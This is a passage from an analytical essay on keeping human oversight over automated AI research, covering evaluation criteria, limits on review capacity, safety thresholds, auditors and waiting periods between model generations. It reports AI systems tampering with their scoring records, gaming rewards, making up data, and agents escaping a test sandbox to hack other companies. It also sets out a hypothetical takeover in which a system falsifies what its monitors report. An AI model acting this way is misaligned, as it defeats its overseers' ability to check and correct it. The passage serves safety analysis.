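| Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents | Yes | From edits, but scores revealed labels | Yes | Less as submissions piled up |
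| Red Queen Gödel Machine | No | Yes | The anchor, not the later reviewers | In writing, more than a fixed reviewer |
| Infinity Machine | Yes | Yes | No | Not in one of three runs |

People set the whole criterion in 12 of the 15 cases, so the first premise is largely true as a claim about who chose. The three exceptions all date from 2025 or 2026. The premise is much weaker as a claim about whether the criterion was valid. Only FunSearch's criterion was valid without qualification, and in that case mathematicians could write down exactly what they wanted. Oversight requires both that people set the criterion (the third column) and that the criterion is valid (the last column).

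The sample is also biased toward the hopeful view. Researchers tend to publish systems that worked, and a system whose criterion failed early would probably have produced nothing worth publishing. Chen and colleagues note that published papers leave out failed experiments and rejected hypotheses, and that outsiders know about the self-improvement work inside leading AI companies only from what those companies release.

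### Out of reach or off limits

A long record of criteria staying fixed is encouraging only if they stayed fixed because someone protected them. In Zoph and Le's search, auto-sklearn, VeLO and the learned discount factor, the criterion was safe because the optimizer had no action that could affect it, so these cases are little evidence that a criterion would be safe from a system that can write and run code.

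The systems that do write code are better evidence. Keeping the scoring outside the code they could change was enough for FunSearch, Eureka and AlphaEvolve. EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine could tamper with records that their scores depended on, and both did. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents had no such access, yet some worked out labels from the scores. Design can therefore stop a capable optimizer from rewriting the criterion it is scored on, but is less reliable at stopping the optimizer from learning too much about that criterion.

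Chen and colleagues describe a proposal that goes further: the control has to run somewhere the agent can't reach, because whatever influences an agent can also influence a control inside the agent's own software. That is feasible for a single scoring script. It is harder when agents do the whole research job, because they may also prepare the test data and repair the infrastructure that the scoring runs on, which would put much of what used to be outside the search within their reach.

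Search always needs a signal, but that guarantees only that there will be some criterion. The signal can come from another program. According to Chen and colleagues, at least five separate lines of work in 2026 let the evaluator improve along with the system it scores, because researchers had concluded that a static evaluator can't keep up with an improving system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is part of this trend. Its designers had a good reason to let the criterion change, and other developers will have the same reason.

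The claim that people will keep control of the aim has better support. Drexler separates tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or making a fast trade, from strategic ones. Speed can force people to hand over tactical decisions. Strategic decisions leave more time and have higher stakes, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by making the choice themselves. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

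Choosing among options gives people control only if nobody has slanted the options. Drexler analyzes this too. Let V be the value of a plan if people adopt it and P the probability that they do. An adviser trained to produce results will maximize

$$
P \times V
$$

whereas an adviser scored on what happens if people take its advice will maximize V alone. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and managers would accept it half the time, while another is worth 8 and they would accept it 90% of the time. The first adviser compares 5 with 7.2 and recommends the worse plan. It can also raise its score by making a plan sound better than it is. The second adviser recommends the plan worth 10 and gains nothing from persuasion.

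Drexler prefers the second kind of adviser, but he also expects competition to favor systems whose advice people like. A research agent that writes up its own results for a busy manager is in a similar position if its training rewards the manager's approval. The agent then influences the manager's decisions, even though the manager keeps the authority to make them.

### Aims without an agreed score

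Nearly every criterion in the table is a number that a program can compute. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls work judged this way "number-go-up" and distinguishes it from normal science and conceptual research, which are harder to judge. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was informative and whether an explanation fits the data. They have a good record of judging this, because new experiments and mathematical checks eventually expose many errors. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing. AI research contains all three kinds, and the older record is mostly about number-go-up work.

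This matters most for safety. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because capabilities are easier to score. Coding and mathematics problems have known answers, but properties such as not deceiving people or not seeking power are hard even to define, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of that awareness in 29%.

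The problem can arise even if no model deceives anyone. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues assume research agents that are not trying to sabotage anything. Developers can't safely put a very capable model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so safety research has to aim at stand-ins such as honesty. Safety research also includes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Agents could then produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment and lead developers to release a dangerous model.

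A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay argues that capabilities and safety differ in their outermost loop. A company can check its capabilities work against revenue, and can recover from a failure and try again, whereas the final check on safety is human judgment, which may be wrong. This contrast is slightly overstated, since agents have faked plenty of capability scores. But customers will eventually notice if a model can't write working code, and they have no comparable way to notice a disposition that appears only in rare situations.

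Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks much safety research is normal science, with the advantage that researchers can inspect and rerun their subjects at computer speed. He also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent a story that good. If Bob were far more intelligent, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. People who can't judge a piece of research directly can still learn how the system that produced it tends to behave.

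He plans to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve the ways of judging everything else. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can recover them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed.

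These experiments would be informative, but they all use questions for which someone knows the answer. Applying their results to questions with no known answer is an extrapolation, and it becomes riskier the more those questions differ from the test questions. Carlsmith concludes that safe automation has "a real shot" but could plausibly fail in several ways, including through a lack of time.

### Two views of where automation leads

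Whether AI research resembles the older cases also depends on how far and how fast automation goes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Among participants with strong views, one group expected rapid progress toward systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. The report describes four models behind these expectations.

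| Model | What happens to progress | What happens to people's role |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, explosion | AI does a growing share of the work, and the gains compound | Involvement and understanding fall toward zero |
| Productivity multiplier, fizzle | Automation grows, but capabilities level off early | It shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do limit the pace | People stay closely involved |
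| Expanding pie | It may be very fast, but keeps requiring new kinds of contribution | People stay central |

The history in the first table looks most like the expanding pie. After programs took over the choice of architectures, people worked on search spaces, benchmarks and training recipes. They wrote evaluators once agents took over experiments. The hopeful argument depends on there always being another such job.

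Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon, because each group can explain away evidence for the other's view. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one group could see a limit to its intelligence and the other a software problem that developers would soon fix. The older record could likewise show either that automation always creates new work for people or that people have been moving up through a limited series of higher-level tasks and have not yet reached the last one.

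The two groups did broadly agree that an extreme acceleration is possible and deserves preparation now. The discussion also supported the concern that human oversight would probably decline as AI took on more of the research, even though close supervision is possible in principle. The systems' work would be harder to read, people would have less time to read it, and competition would push companies to move fast.

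### Twenty checks a day

The claim that oversight is an outer criterion treats people like a scoring script, but people can check only so much. Suppose the reviewers at a laboratory can check 20 results a day, that 1% of all results are harmful, and that a reviewer always recognizes a harmful one. If the laboratory produces N results a day, the expected number of harmful results that nobody checks is

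$$
0.01 \times (N - 20)
$$

| Results a day | Share checked | Harmful results unchecked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.8 |

At 25 results a day, a harmful one slips through about every 20 days, but at 1,000 a day, almost ten slip through daily. Oversight fails even though the reviewers, their standards and their daily quota have not changed and nobody has tampered with anything.

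To get back to 0.05 unchecked harmful results a day at the higher volume, the laboratory would have to check 995 results, or lower the share of harmful ones from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20,000. It could also have an AI system pick which 20 results to check, but those 20 would have to include 99.5% of the harmful ones. AI assistance may well provide part of the improvement needed. Chan and colleagues point out that more capable systems could make fewer errors than people, which would reduce the need for checking, but that faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision. If the harmful share fell to 0.1%, about one harmful result a day would still go unchecked, 20 times as many as at the start.

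Drexler could correctly reply that monitoring happens outside the research loop and doesn't have to slow it down. But if the loop becomes 40 times faster while monitoring stays the same, each result gets only a fortieth as much attention. His argument therefore doesn't show that people can monitor the research enough.

Lermen estimates the real gap by assuming 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens per second, or about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading full time can read about 10⁸ words a day, so the agents write roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity, which doubles about every seven months, the ratio reaches about a million in four years. At that rate, the imaginary laboratory would go from 25 results a day to 1,000 in about three years.

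Counting every token exaggerates the problem, since nobody read human researchers' private thoughts either. Reviewers mostly need to see results and decisions. But someone or some system has to condense the rest, and Lermen argues that people then depend on the condensing system, which must itself be trustworthy. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark that put seven leading models in situations where the only honest course was to admit failure. The models failed to do so in 34.2% of cases. When data were missing, all seven made some up, differing only in whether they disclosed it.

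Code review shows some signs of strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied more than 2,000 open-source projects with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable use of AI, both in early 2024 and in mid-2026. But comments per thousand lines in these reviewed changes fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate, and for changes written with AI they fell to 36%.

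Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that reviewers write at least as many comments as before, but spread over almost three times as much code. This would be a milder form of the laboratory's problem, in which effort holds steady while coverage falls, and the review rate alone would not have shown it.

The decline in comments could have harmless causes. The code may be cleaner or wordier, or reviewers may leave routine remarks to automated tools. Bodkin and colleagues call the trend suggestive. Open-source projects may also differ from projects inside an AI company.

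Reviewers may also become less careful. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which people stopped double-checking a process that had worked well. In the example, 20 checks a day turn up a harmful result about once a week. If the systems become ten times safer, reviewers find one about every 50 working days, and a reviewer who has stopped looking closely could go months without any sign of the lapse.

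### Noticing that a criterion is wrong

Even unlimited checking would only measure results against the existing standard. Oversight also includes noticing that the standard is wrong, as the hospital's staff did when they saw that tumors were being missed despite a low error rate. No scoring script tests its own standard this way, so oversight can't be just one more outer criterion.

A program can sometimes detect that its own metric has become misleading. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter language model without human involvement. Midway through, it detected that some candidates were setting records on its development metric while their results on an external target stayed flat. It then began to treat a high score on that metric as evidence against a candidate. Its final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard,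 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

This is impressive, and it weakens the claim that only people can catch a misleading metric. But the system could catch it because it had a second measure to compare with, which people had chosen. The system could not have learned from the run that the leaderboard was a poor goal. Chen and colleagues observe that no benchmark tests whether a system can recognize a poor goal, although someone could build one now from deliberately outdated goals. They suggest measuring, for instance, whether a system abandons a line of work while its score is still rising, and how much evidence it needs before it does.

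For now, this part of oversight depends on people who understand the work, and handing the work to AI can erode that understanding. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, though that person may not have understood it. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. In randomized experiments they cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, but were not significantly faster on average.

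Chan and colleagues offer a more reassuring comparison with programming. Most programmers never read the machine instructions that their code turns into, and higher-level languages have let them write more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. Programmers can work this way because a compiler follows precise rules and its bugs are rare, whereas a research agent that receives a one-paragraph request has to guess much of what its user wants. If the hospital's staff stopped looking at scans, they could still read the error rate, but they would lose the experience that let them recognize what it left out.

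### Do criteria fail as optimizers get stronger?

The pessimistic argument also starts from the record. Criteria for open-ended aims have flaws, and stronger optimizers find flaws that weaker ones miss, so every such criterion will fail once the optimizer is strong enough. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike gives one reason to expect this. The tasks AI can do get harder as it improves, but the tasks people can reliably evaluate do not. Leike proposes using AI to help people evaluate.

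Lermen goes further, arguing that poor oversight combined with very fast progress could lead to a failure that nobody can undo, because a sufficiently capable system could stop people from retraining or replacing it. In his scenario, the system falsifies what its monitors report, acquires computing power elsewhere and sabotages competing AI projects, then takes over the physical infrastructure it needs. Lermen acknowledges that some of these steps require abilities that current systems lack, and each additional step that has to succeed makes the outcome less likely.

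The evidence for the general argument has its own selection problem, because nobody has a reason to write about the scoring in a run where it works. H59 is a good story that researchers have retold for decades. In studies that counted every case, such as the reanalysis of tuning runs and Anthropic's check of its agents' transcripts, failures were a minority, although the counts include only failures the checks could detect.

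The record also does not show exploitation rising steadily with optimizer strength. AIDE²'s final agent hacked less often than its starting agent, and later ImageNet networks lost slightly less accuracy on new images than earlier ones, but reward-seeking in o3 grew during training. For some criteria, greater strength is harmless, since a more powerful search for cap sets can only find larger ones. The argument therefore applies only to criteria with exploitable flaws, and even then a stronger optimizer may find it easier to do the task properly than to cheat.

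People also caught and repaired many failures, including those in EURISKO, Sakana's kernel tests and SWE-bench. This supports the hopeful side, but less than it seems to. Unnoticed failures can't be listed, so the track record doesn't show what share people catch. Repairs also took time. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI gave up on it. That delay did little harm because people can tolerate a faulty benchmark for a while. Carlsmith notes that people can restart a failed training run but may not get a second attempt after a flawed safety case for a dangerous model.

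The record therefore gives good reason to expect that people will have to replace any particular criterion for an aim like safety, but it doesn't show that they will do so too late.

### Fixing the procedure for change

If criteria have to change, people could instead keep the procedure for changing them fixed. The procedure would specify who may propose a change, what evidence it needs, who decides, and which rules apply in the meantime. Many constitutions work this way, allowing laws to change often while the procedure for making them seldom changes.

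Bodkin and colleagues' proposal comes close to this view, though they do not state it in general terms. Independent auditors would question researchers about work that AI helped to produce, and a failed audit would pause any release that depends on that work. The grading standards and thresholds could be revised regularly in light of experience. A separate board would watch for auditors whose standards diverge or who rely too much on AI. It would also hear appeals, and the restrictions would remain in force while an appeal is pending.

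They also cite a survey of AI researchers that helps explain why a permanent threshold is unattractive. One participant said that the more concrete a red line for automated research becomes, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. A revisable threshold can be concrete now and still be changed next year.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a small technical version of the same idea, since its reviewers change but the rule for replacing them does not. That rule was too narrow to correct one reviewer's bias toward AI-written papers, so the researchers had to correct it themselves. A procedure can be wrong just as a criterion can, and at some point people have to judge it without another rule.

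Even a sound procedure needs enough reviewers. If the laboratory with 1,000 results a day has a board that meets once a month, almost 300 harmful results go unchecked between meetings. A company can also follow its procedure exactly and still loosen its standards because a competitor is ahead. Making standards easier to tighten than to loosen helps, as Bodkin and colleagues do by keeping restrictions in force during an appeal. However, this delays useful work when the restriction is a mistake.

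People can stop using a system before they have a better criterion. The hospital can withdraw its network the day someone notices the missed tumors, and decide later how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one tumor.

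## Measures for keeping oversight fixed

No rival hospital gains when the hospital withdraws its network, but an AI company that holds back a model can lose customers, its lead, and the model's help in building the next one. Its managers can therefore gain from a lenient standard. A rule they can rewrite on their own is only partly protected, even if no agent can change it.

### Tracking how much of the work AI does

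Governments see little of what happens inside AI companies. Toner and colleagues found that information about automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. They recommend collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones.

AISI's primer of November 30, 2026 covers actions developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. AISI is concerned that faster research could bring dangerous abilities sooner, for instance in cyberattacks and biology, and leave less time to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. It also points out that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models shapes the next one more.

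The British government had published a letter from AISI to Prime Minister Andy Burnham the day before, which, according to ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), contains indicators of this kind. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic's figure for research and development led by AI was 26%, up from under 1% in February.

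Suppose a researcher spends two hours a day checking what agents have done. If the agents did half a working day of work, the researcher has 30 minutes to check each hour of it. If they did six working days of work, the researcher has two and a half minutes per hour. The published indicators measure how much the agents do, but an overseer also needs to know how much of that work people check and how often they find a mistake on a second look.

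Regular reporting would help outsiders notice when a criterion changes, though it would not stop anyone from changing it. AISI can't insist on such reporting, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it explained that it does not seek to impose requirements but hopes to develop practices that could later inform formal standards. Burnham wants to go further and is seeking a G-20 agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The article also reports that AISI sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

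### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. When a model crosses one, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. Setting the threshold beforehand makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing a valuable new model, that the model's abilities are not a concern.

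The 2025 versions give examples of such thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" level at a model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the "Critical" level was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for replacing an entry-level remote researcher and another for fitting about two years of normal progress into one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for AI progress well above historical rates and another for automating any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

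Two of the companies have since reported crossing a threshold. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its models to get that rating. By late November Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for a dramatic speed-up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The thresholds therefore led both companies to admit publicly what they might have preferred not to.

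The companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, its board approved changes after consulting a trust set up to guard the company's mission. At OpenAI, an internal safety group made recommendations and the leadership decided. Both companies revised their thresholds that year. Anthropic split a single threshold for AI research into the two described above. OpenAI dropped its "medium" level, eight months after repairing SWE-bench partly to measure that level. Neither change necessarily loosened the policy, since splitting a threshold can make it more precise and OpenAI kept the levels that called for stronger safeguards.

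Outsiders could compare the old and new versions because the companies had published both. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Such a law makes it harder for a company to change its thresholds quietly, though it doesn't stop the company from changing them.

People set the thresholds and keep them constant between revisions. Their validity is less certain, because a company has to decide what counts as AI improving itself. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish this from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. An agent that fixes a bug in a training script is doing routine maintenance, but thousands of such fixes can considerably speed up development of the next model.

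### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary safety commitments that President Trump published on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, signed them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the result continued self-regulation.

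The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

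An auditor hired on December 31 may therefore have to wait a month for the standards to audit against. The companies also set no deadline for finishing the audits. An outside auditor can notice that a criterion has stopped measuring what people want, because the auditor doesn't share the staff's habits or deadlines. But a company that writes the standards, pays the auditor and can leave the accord keeps some control over the criterion. A government-appointed board would be more independent. Trump plans to create one with ten members to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

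Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can look for problems that nobody mentioned, whereas an auditor who works from documents mostly sees what the company hands over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company committed to this arrangement on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. He adds that the White House accord recommends similar steps to the rest of the industry.

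METR's assessment of Anthropic shows both the benefits and the limits of inside access. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that Anthropic commissioned the report and that METR has close ties to the industry. But METR took no payment and publicly disputed how Anthropic had described its speed-up. Even so, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

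The number of agents is a bigger obstacle. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. METR's assessment team amounted to about one full-time person for every 12,000 agents. At that ratio, an evaluator can read only a small sample of what the agents do, and will usually learn more by examining how the company checks their work.

### Preparing to slow down

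In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it within a day, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the case for acting early, which is that a slowdown needs cooperation between companies and eventually governments, and they can't arrange it in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world may at some point need to pace AI progress.

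The statement concerns people's authority to stop the research, which they can lose even if every score and threshold stays the same. It leaves open who would decide that the time had come, and on what evidence.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies find it hard to slow down on their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A laboratory can take the lead by continuing if its rival slows down, and it falls behind if it slows down while its rival continues.

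A company can still pause training on its own after a serious scare. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. Pausing before anything has gone wrong is harder to justify to investors and staff.

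Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This works best for inexpensive practices that attract employees or customers. A long delay is more expensive, and its benefits go partly to competitors and the public.

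### A speed limit on self-improvement

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and government power to slow or block risky development. According to Constantin, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a check at release would come too late.

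The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Suppose that building a model takes *b* days once the newest model may help, and that the wait lasts *w* days. If each generation has to go through both, then

$$
\text{generations per year} = \frac{365}{b + w}
$$

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
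|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait has little effect while people still do much of the work and each model takes half a year to develop. If AI cut development time to five days, the wait would still limit the company to about four generations a year. This estimate somewhat overstates the effect, because older models can keep working on the next one during the wait.

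Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 19 generations a year in the fastest case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this wait and the one Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure to keep pace with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. In his view, even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

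A wait gives people time for oversight but doesn't determine how they use it. The best available example is a different kind of delay: Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company reports that the postponement helped it move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It's unclear how serious these issues were, or how many it would have fixed anyway. Moving the staff without delaying the model might have achieved some of this.

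### Regulatory capture and the case against delay

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by supporting rules that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic is accused of this because it supports regulation.

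Skeptics saw Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy, a reasonable suspicion given the company's position. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American reported similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic call for a pause, which came days after the company confidentially filed to go public.

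The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so they could help Anthropic keep competitors out. The version of the waiting period that Anthropic has adopted applies only to models that advance the frontier. If every company had to follow it, it would mainly slow whichever one was ahead, while a company catching up could keep using its latest model. This would be an odd rule for a market leader to choose if it only wanted to protect its lead.

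Karpf's main question, whether the industry should police itself at all, doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A federal law would at least take the final decision away from the companies. It would protect a threshold or waiting period better than any company policy can, although companies would still try to influence how Congress wrote the law and who enforced it.

Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first and people would go without its benefits in the meantime. He also thinks that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A delay that binds only some developers could likewise let their rivals get ahead. Amodei describes leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. If a less careful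 company then took the lead, the delay could make the outcome worse.

This objection is strong against long delays by a single company, but weaker against a rule that covers everyone close to the frontier. Others think the companies should act without waiting for such a rule. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, wants pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

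### Which small-loop practices scale to a company

Three practices kept criteria useful in the smaller systems, and each has a counterpart in a company.

| Practice in small loops | Counterpart in a company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test data | Evaluators keep private tests | Every result reveals something about the test |
| Separate signals for search and selection | A different team, with different evidence, decides on release | Both teams may rely on the same AI judges |
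| Human approval of evaluators | Named people approve any change to important tests | People miss flaws too |

An evaluator can reuse a hidden test on many models if the company learns little from the results. Suppose an outside evaluator holds 1,000 independent questions and tells the company only whether each of 12 models passed. Even if the company responds differently to each series of passes and failures, there are fewer than 4,096 models it could submit. Under the bound from Bertran and colleagues, with 95% confidence, every one of these models would score within 8 points of its true score. After 1,000 answers, the bound would allow a gap of 59 points, which is practically no protection. An evaluator should therefore not run the hidden test every time a developer wants to compare two settings.

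Anthropic's search for safer training methods provides encouraging evidence at a moderate scale, because the best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen. However, hidden benchmarks don't help if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, and they measure only what their designers thought to ask.

The evidence for separate signals is strongest in small loops such as AIDE², which used a private grade to reject rewrites that looked better on the public score. A company can do something similar by letting researchers optimize one set of measurements and having an independent team decide using another. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over how to describe its speed-up suggests that a separate judge can reach a different conclusion, but it is a single case. Having separate teams isn't enough, because they may share the same blind spots if both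 use Claude to grade Claude's work.

Human approval of evaluators is the easiest practice to extend to 30,000 agents, because a company can use one test to judge many results. Reviewers with time for 20 checks a day can't read everything the agents produce, but they could examine each proposed change to the tests the company uses to decide which results to keep. The company could also log these approvals so that an outside auditor could check them without seeing much confidential research.

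Even careful approval can fail. Serious flaws remained in SWE-bench Verified after engineers had reviewed it. People who approve an evaluator therefore need to test it against an anchor and examine it again once agents start optimizing for it.
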